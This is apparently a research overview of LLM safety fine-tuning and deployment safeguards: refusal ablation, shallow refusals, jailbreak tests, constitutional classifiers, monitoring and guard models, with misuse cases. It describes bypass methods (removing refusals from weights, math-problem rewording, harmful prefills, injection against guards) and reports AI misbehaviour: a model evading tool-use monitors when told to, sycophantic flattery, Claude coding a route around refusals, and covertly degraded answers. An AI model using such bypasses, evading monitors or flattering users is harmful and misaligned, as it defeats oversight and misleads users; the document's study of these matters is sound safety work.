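| 1 billion | 57% | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
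| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, which is the most direct evidence that safety fine-tuning had left the models' knowledge intact. The capability that the refusals had hidden roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest. A safety test of the released versions would not have shown this increase, because most of them scored close to zero regardless of size.

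The safety gap, which is the difference between the released and altered versions, grew from 0.32 to 0.65. It dipped slightly at 70 billion parameters because the released model of that size already complied with 18% of the requests.

Better knowledge explains only part of the growth. The largest altered model also complied more often than the smallest, which contributed almost as much to the doubling as its higher accuracy. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, so the small models appear to know more than they do. The product of compliance and accuracy could also overstate the danger at every size, because a model that picks the right option may still write poor instructions. On harmless trivia, removing the refusals lowered answer quality from 80% to 58% in the smallest model, but only from 97% to 92% in the largest.

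The pattern was less consistent in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, complied with 74% of the biology requests before any alteration, so it had hardly any safeguard to remove. The 72-billion-parameter version complied with 21% as released and 92% after the same kind of alteration. Both families date from 2024, and the study included no models with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

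### Refusals a few tokens deep

How can training change a model's answers so much and its knowledge so little? One way to find out is to compare the tuned model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each position in an answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) is the probability that the tuned model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and large when the tuned model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

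Suppose the model could produce only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. If the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 2.65. If, at a later position, the tuned model gives 0.60 and 0.40 and the base model gives 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the tuned and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with 7 billion parameters. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by another model. At each position in an answer, both versions were given the prompt and the answer up to that point, and predicted the next token. Their predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

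Those first tokens vary little. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers supplied an apologetic refusal as the opening words, even the base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because it had already learned from refusals in its pretraining data how such replies continue.

This gives training a shortcut, because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

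P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

The chance that a model gives a harmful answer is the chance that it begins one multiplied by the chance that it continues after beginning. Pushing the first factor close to zero makes the product tiny, even if the second stays the same. Ordinary training does little to change the second factor, because people who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that a grader would penalise.

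*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the later tokens of a refusal provide little training signal because the base model can already predict them. In supervised fine-tuning, the training signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's current probability, so a token at 0.02 gets a signal of 0.98 and one at 0.9 gets only 0.1. The paper's proof assumes later probabilities close to 1, but the measured average was nearer 0.5, which would still leave a sizeable signal. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), early tokens also get more training signal because they influence every later prediction and so collect signal from all of them.

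Because the effect is shallow, the tuned Llama 2 often continued an answer that had already begun harmfully. Qi and colleagues found that it produced harmful content in 42% of cases after five tokens of such an answer and 57% after forty. They then trained it on examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions. The rates fell to between 3% and 5%, the divergence at later positions rose, and general answer quality dropped only slightly. The shallowness therefore comes largely from the choice of training examples, and developers can reduce it by changing them.

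*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how strongly each suppresses unsafe tokens. At positions 20 to 100, the staged version scored 9.0 and the standard version scored 3.3.

### Safety tokens and the internal basis of refusal

To find the words most associated with refusal, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared the base and tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on safe replies to harmful questions. They ranked every token by how much more probable the tuned version made it, and called the top 50 "safety tokens". The first ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "provide" and a comma.

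Without interference, the model in their experiment complied with 33.5% of harmful prompts. Making the 50 tokens more likely cut this to 0.5%, while making 50 random tokens more likely left it at 35.0%. The researchers conclude that safety depends strongly on this small set. However, blocking the safety tokens raised compliance only to 41.5%, so most of the safe behaviour remained without them. The test used only harmful prompts, and a model that says "I cannot" more readily would probably refuse more harmless requests too.

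*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses "safety tokens" differently, to mean the markers that open the assistant's turn in a conversation. When the researchers inserted such a marker partway through a harmful answer, the model's internal activity at that point clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation was clearer the longer the answer had run. The model thus has information about harm that its next words often don't reflect.

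Refusal also seems to have a simple basis inside the network, since Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that it depends heavily on a single feature of a model's internal activity. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that the details vary with the training method. It found no method that could, without drawbacks, spread refusal across the network, keep it separate from general ability and let developers correct it locally.

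### Competing aims and uneven coverage

In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two general reasons why safety training fails. The first is that it competes with other training aims. Post-training rewards a model for following instructions and also for refusing some of them, so a harmful instruction triggers two conflicting behaviors. The model's response depends on which one the wording triggers more strongly.

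The conflict can show up in the training arithmetic too. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, study models that reason before answering. For a small training step,

reasoning performance lost to safety training ≈ −(step size) × (safety gradient · reasoning gradient)

A gradient measures how the loss changes as each weight changes. The dot product of the safety and reasoning gradients multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, improving safety makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues remove the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. They report better safety and no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. But the mathematical guarantee holds only for small steps. When the two aims conflict sharply, the correction discards much of the safety update.

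The other reason is that the safety examples cover only some of the many languages, formats and specialist subjects in the pretraining data. A model can therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no seriously harmful answers to a set of plainly worded requests, but gave such answers to 8% of them after the researchers rewrote them as mathematics problems.

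*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that we should expect such gaps because reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. The paper bases this partly on studies of reasoning, so applying it to safety is an inference. Adding training examples for a neglected format helps with that format, but there is no obvious limit to the number of formats.

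### Do models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a stronger claim, that a tuned model tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour when further training disturbs it. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull. In their theory,

(size of a dataset) × (how much the model's fit to it worsens) ≈ the same value for every dataset

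In the earlier example, pretraining used about 6,700 times as much text as the dialogue stage, so a small disturbance should damage the model's fit to the dialogue about 6,700 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. But the theorem treats all the data as one mixture, while real training happens in sequence. It also relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the researchers consider the theorem's main weakness.

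Their experiments support parts of the idea. In the first, they saved models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example). In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, then levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of a small Llama-style model with more pretraining.

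The second experiment's result could also be explained without elasticity. A model that starts out safer has more safety to lose, and training on unsafe examples directly teaches unsafe behaviour. Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning, and another in which the effects of some alignment training did not last. Elasticity is a plausible tendency, but these experiments don't establish it as a general rule for today's much larger models.

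### Does training on reasoning or principles reach deeper?

The evidence that safety training has shallow effects comes mostly from models that learned to give short refusals. The effects might extend further into the response if a model learns to assess whether a request is harmful before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an explicit assessment and then a decision. The trained and untrained versions diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference then faded. Training had moved the safeguard to a more sensible place, but the rest of the answer still depended on that one decision.

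Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six smaller models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. In the paper's example, those answers had a lower average KL divergence from the model's earlier version than the safe answers did, which suggests that the old behaviour persisted. The earlier versions were already tuned assistants, so this doesn't show that the failures originated in pretraining.

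The student models were also inconsistent. For many of the prompts they failed, more than half of eight new attempts were safe. Choosing the attempt with internal activity least like that of the earlier version reduced harmful compliance by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but it also somewhat reduced performance in mathematics and general knowledge.

The evidence on training models on principles conflicts. Khursheed and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which explaining the reasons behind rules helped models apply them. In their own experiment, they taught gpt-oss-20b a written constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the rule against harm in one type of request. Halfway through, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution left out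 the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the rule itself doesn't explain it.

Giving reasons for the rules made little difference either, but the reason tested was odd: the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A better argument might have lasted longer. The training did change how the models reasoned when they complied with harmful requests. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

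## What does the provider of a hosted model add?

Safety fine-tuning and its gaps are copied along with the model's weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also add safeguards around the model, monitor how people use it, and change any of this after release. To see what each safeguard contributes, suppose a customer of a hosted service asks for the fake bank message from the first section.

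### From sign-up to suspension

A provider's first checks happen before the customer types anything. Providers tie requests to an account, refuse service in some countries and look for signs of stolen payment cards or fake identities. These checks have limits. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

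A provider can also use what it knows about an account to change how the model responds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released that September. The model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

The service adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the customer's message. The provider writes the prompt for its own app, and businesses that build on the programming interface write their own. A provider can change a system prompt in minutes, but the prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it.

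Next, an input classifier, usually a much smaller model, checks the request for forbidden content. It covers only the subjects it was trained on. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block includes malware and phishing that delivers malware, but excludes fraud without malware. The bank message could therefore pass this filter, leaving the main model's safety training to deal with it.

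That training is still improving. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model does start to write the message, an output classifier can check the answer as it appears and stop it partway. Some services pass a flagged request to another model instead of simply refusing. With Fable 5, for example, a less capable Claude model answers it.

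The provider can also record conversations and look for patterns across them. One fake bank message might be for a staff training exercise, but ten thousand that name forty banks would not be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who were told they were meeting humans. The studio's system prompt looked like ordinary role-play. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time would have had little to detect.

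Monitoring matters more when a model can take actions as well as produce text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model is exceeding its authority, at "significant compute cost". The monitor can stop a task automatically. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers instructed it to try.

The provider's last step is to suspend the account. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. These figures don't show how many bans were wrongful, because most banned users never appealed, and many of the accounts were probably disposable.

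Banned users often come back. In the largest campaign to copy Claude's abilities that Anthropic has measured, operators it says are affiliated with Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved their traffic to another. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July 2026. A model trained on such exchanges can acquire some of Claude's abilities, but not the safeguards around Claude.

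### How much two safeguards stop together

Suppose that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and that a filter tested on its own catches 90% of them. If their failures are independent,

share that gets through = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Of 10,000 harmful requests, 500 get past the model. The filter stops 450 of those, and 50 get through. But the general formula is

share that gets through = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model has failed)

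and the second factor may be much larger than 10%. A request worded strangely enough to fool the model may fool the filter too, especially if both learned from similar examples. If the filter caught only 40% of the requests that had fooled the model, 3% would get through. In the worst case, the filter misses every request that the model misses. Then 5% get through and the filter has added no protection, although it still catches 90% of harmful requests when tested alone.

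*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how independent safeguards are at Anthropic, using about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity with two classifiers built from separate language models. The two classifiers tended to rank the attacks similarly by how suspicious they were. The probe agreed with the larger classifier less closely than the smaller one did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data.

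Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. A provider can gain more from adding a safeguard that makes different mistakes than from adding one that is just as accurate but fails on the same requests as the first.

### Constitutional classifiers

The probe is part of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the most thoroughly documented filter at any provider. The classifiers are named after a constitution, a written list of rules that separates allowed from forbidden content. Developers use the rules to generate training examples, so they can retrain the filter when the rules change.

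The first version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that this version increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues later found that some attacks got through because each classifier saw only half of the exchange. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

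In the resulting system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe computes a score as the model writes each token:

probe score = w · a + b

Here a is a long list of numbers describing the model's internal activity, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The software averages the scores over recent tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to trigger the filter. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activity. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

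If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The software then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives +2, the classifier gives −3 and the system blocks anything above 0. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the answer continues. The probe can have a low threshold for raising an alarm because a false alarm often uses some computing time without blocking the user. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

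Anthropic tested each design by paying outsiders to attack it and try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The table shows how many attacks got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Computing use is relative to the older two-classifier system.

| Design | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
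|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the newer system uses less computing power. If the older system added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the newer one, at 3.5% of that, adds a little under 1%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

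The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The two rates they compare also cover only one filter, for a narrow group of weapons, and leave out refusals by the model itself or by any other filter.

The security results are encouraging but rest on few successful attacks. Testers found one serious attack in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 3.7 expected at the older system's rate. Even at that rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The protected models, questions and payments also differed between tests. In about 1,700 hours of testing the final design, nobody found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such attacks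 on the third design in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a successful jailbreak may make the model's answers worse, and so less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that lower the score less.

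### Why most blocked requests can be innocent

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the others. For a million requests,

harmful requests blocked = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

harmless requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

innocent share of blocked requests = 4,995 ÷ (950 + 4,995) ≈ 84%

The filter correctly classifies more than 99% of requests, but about 83% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would lower that share to about 34%. If the rate stayed at 0.5% and harmful requests were ten times rarer, the share would rise to 98%.

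A provider may accept many false alarms when a missed request could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". This margin was very wide for Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology questions blocked because Anthropic thought the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A user who wanted help with a lab result could get an answer from a weaker model instead.

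Two months later, Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's rules and retrained it. This cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. A drop in blocked requests can therefore mean a more accurate filter, a more permissive policy, or both.

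### Patching, rolling back and withdrawing

A provider can also correct mistakes after release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

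The company thinks the problem arose because several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. One change was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote and could not be recalled.

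The update had passed OpenAI's review, however. The model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. Because OpenAI controls the model centrally, it could release the flawed update to ChatGPT's users within two days and also undo it within days.

A provider can patch a filter quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The government's order in June followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained another classifier and restored the model on July 1. By Anthropic's measurements, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

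The original danger seems to have been modest. In one case in the report, Fable 5 had written code to show how a vulnerability could be exploited. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Customers still lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Someone who runs downloaded weights doesn't face that kind of interruption.

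### Wider access for people the provider has vetted

A filter usually has to judge a request without information about who sent it or why. The same question about a software flaw may come from the company that has to fix it or from someone who wants to break in. Providers therefore offer some customers looser safeguards after checking who they are and what work they do.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with fewer restrictions for approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two ways to get access to the newer version, one for security teams and one for life scientists. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak Blue, for defensive security work.

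Vetting can reduce both errors in the worked example, because approved users get fewer false alarms and the provider can keep strict filters for everyone else. But the provider decides who qualifies. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive techniques have a much harder time getting special access than those who study defence.

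### The break-in at Hugging Face

False alarms from a provider's safeguards can hinder the response to an emergency. When Hugging Face staff investigated a break-in in July 2026, they had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

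They turned to Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Using AI models for the analysis, they finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The stolen credentials mentioned in the log also never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face didn't name the providers that had blocked it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had listed log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. A written policy like this doesn't guarantee that a filter will recognise such work when the input is full of real attack code.

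Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the OpenAI models involved in the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which implies that the experiment ran without them. Safeguards did, however, obstruct Hugging Face's investigation.

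David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, used the episode to argue that American companies should not restrict tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, told Fortune (2026) that leading American proprietary models were dangerous to rely on during an attack.

Hugging Face said in its disclosure that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised others to have their own capable model ready before an incident. Vetted access might also have helped, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the break-in.

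### Biological research that Anthropic found on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of misuse included five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons work. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't accuse any of them of intending harm. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. The cases do show, in unusual detail, what each safeguard caught and missed.

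In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Because of that combination, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The platform later sent other companies' more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude had written much of the code for this routing, treating the task as a fix for needless refusals.

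A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Because of filters on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher ended up using two older, weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mostly clerical help. This is perhaps the best evidence in the disclosure that filters reduced the help a user received, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how useful the answers were.

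The biology classifier allowed most of the work in the other three cases because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. In about an hour, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could be used as medicines or weapons.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends, and that using a model for advanced biology requires vetted users, account checks and stored records. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, made a similar case for trusted access in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

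Storing records conflicts with privacy, however. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep none of their data, and the platform in the first case used a service with such an agreement to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic is introducing a system for large customers that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves human review to the customer. This protects confidential data, but the provider has to trust the customer's staff to investigate suspicious activity.

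### Guardrails that customers cannot inspect

A customer of a hosted model can test how it behaves but can't examine its weights, filters or thresholds. The provider may not announce that the filters or thresholds exist. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic mentioned in its technical documentation that the models would give people developing advanced language models less effective help without telling them. After a public outcry, the company apologised and made this safeguard visible (Willison, 2026).

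Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner. But a user who doesn't know that a safeguard has intervened can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, and has no reason to appeal or try another model.

Visible safeguards can change without warning too. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it has since promised to explain even small changes. Anthropic says its published list of blocked uses may change as it learns from experience. A hospital or bank that tests a hosted model therefore needs to test it again later, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

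Customers may not know which model is answering them. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its hosted customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Those customers thought they were using Kimi, but safety tests on Kimi's downloadable weights would have revealed little about the answers they were getting. Their data also went to a company they had not chosen.

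## Which of those protections can a self-hosting deployer rebuild?

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines starts with none of the provider's system-level safeguards, but it can rebuild most of them. It can screen requests and answers, check who its users are, keep logs, limit what the model can do and replace any part that fails.

These protections cover only the deployer's own copy of the model. A bank that builds a staff assistant on an open model can add a filter that stops employees from using the assistant to write the fake bank message from the earlier sections, but that filter doesn't restrict a fraudster who downloads the same model.

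### From a written policy to a blocked message

The main part of a filter is a guard model, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. Many guards learn a fixed list of harm categories in training. These guards suit a deployer only if its rules match the list, and the bank may find no category for messages that impersonate banks. Newer guards take the policy as input along with each text, so the deployer can change the rules without retraining the guard.

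OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, available with about 120 or 20 billion parameters, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the deployer supplies a policy at run time, and the model reasons from it in writing before giving a label. Staff can read the reasoning to see why a rule misfires, though OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented content that doesn't match the policy.

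Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, skips the reasoning. It has 3 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. The deployer writes the policy as a yes/no question, adds a line about context and strictness, and attaches the text to be judged. The software then reads the raw scores that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", here z_yes and z_no, and computes

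safety score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

For the bank, the question might be "Does this message impersonate a bank to obtain a password?" If z_yes is 2 and z_no is −1, the score is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 0.37) = 0.95. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the software flags the message. The deployer's own code can then block the message, send a standard reply or pass the case to a person.

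The threshold matters most in borderline cases. In Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a request on a children's platform for a scary story about man-eating monsters scores 0.531. The default threshold flags it, but a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. The wording of the question also affects the score. In the same guide, one abusive message scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech.

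In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite harmless texts to teach their model to tell similar rules apart. Each rewritten text broke one rule but not a similar one, such as a rule on physical violence but not one on kidnapping. The text then served as a "yes" example for the question about the first rule and a "no" example for the question about the second.

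### What the developers measured

Guard developers usually report an F1 score, which combines two rates:

- precision = correctly flagged texts ÷ all flagged texts
- recall = correctly flagged texts ÷ all texts that break the policy
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives Mistral's own measurements of both guards, from Calvi and colleagues and the model card, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*.

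| F1 score | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Average over text safety tests | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Policies unlike those in Shieldstral's training | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| ToxicChat (real chatbot requests) | 79.8% | 84.1% |
| RTP-LX prompts (28 languages) | 83.9% | 70.3% |

Mistral had an interest in the outcome, but its figures for the rival model, gpt-oss-safeguard, are close to OpenAI's own. On an older moderation test, OpenAI reports 82.9% for the smaller version, and Mistral measured 84.0%. OpenAI reports 79.9% for that version on ToxicChat.

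An F1 score doesn't give the false-alarm rate, but Calvi and colleagues published enough detail from a validation set to calculate it for unfamiliar policies. Shieldstral's precision there was 92.0% and its recall 85.7%, so it wrongly flagged roughly one in eight of the texts that did not break the rule. The texts that didn't break the rule were deliberate near misses, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. But violations made up about 62% of the set. They are far rarer in a real service, so most of the texts flagged there can be innocent.

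OpenAI also ran a much harder test, in which a guard had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was right on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, slightly ahead of the far bigger GPT-5 at 43.2%. A guard can score this low and still be accurate on each policy. If it was right about each of ten policies 93% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Still, a deployer with many policies should expect the guard to often get at least one of them wrong. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a guard that works directly from the policy.

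Language coverage is uneven. Mistral lists twelve languages for Shieldstral, mostly European, and warns that reliability varies among them. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in fourteen languages, but the test used general-knowledge questions in a chat, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model labels content. At the highest reasoning setting, the smaller model scored 80.2% in German and 52.6% in Yoruba. Neither Mistral's list nor OpenAI's test includes Hausa.

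The two guards also differ in speed. Shieldstral needs one pass through a small model, or several passes for several separate policies, and fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before answering, which OpenAI says makes it hard to use on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its similar in-house model checks, and sometimes runs that check in parallel with the conversation. Running it in parallel shortens the wait, but users may see a harmful answer before the guard flags it.

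A guard can also be fooled by the text it reads. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make a model print a phrase that its standing instructions forbade. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this less important because users don't talk to the guard directly, but that is only partly reassuring because the guard still reads what they write.

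### Outside tests

Few outsiders have tested these two guards. One exception, *CourtGuard* (2026), proposes a rival method. It compares gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with several procedures built on the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. Its own multi-step procedure performed best overall, with a recall of 95.7%. If that result holds elsewhere, a deployer could get good results from a general model and a careful procedure, though each request would take more computing.

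Tests of other guards show that fixed categories can be a poor fit for a deployer's own rules. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of AI agents using tools, under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories, caught 26.2% of the violations in that test and 2.25% on DynaBench, an older test of custom rules.

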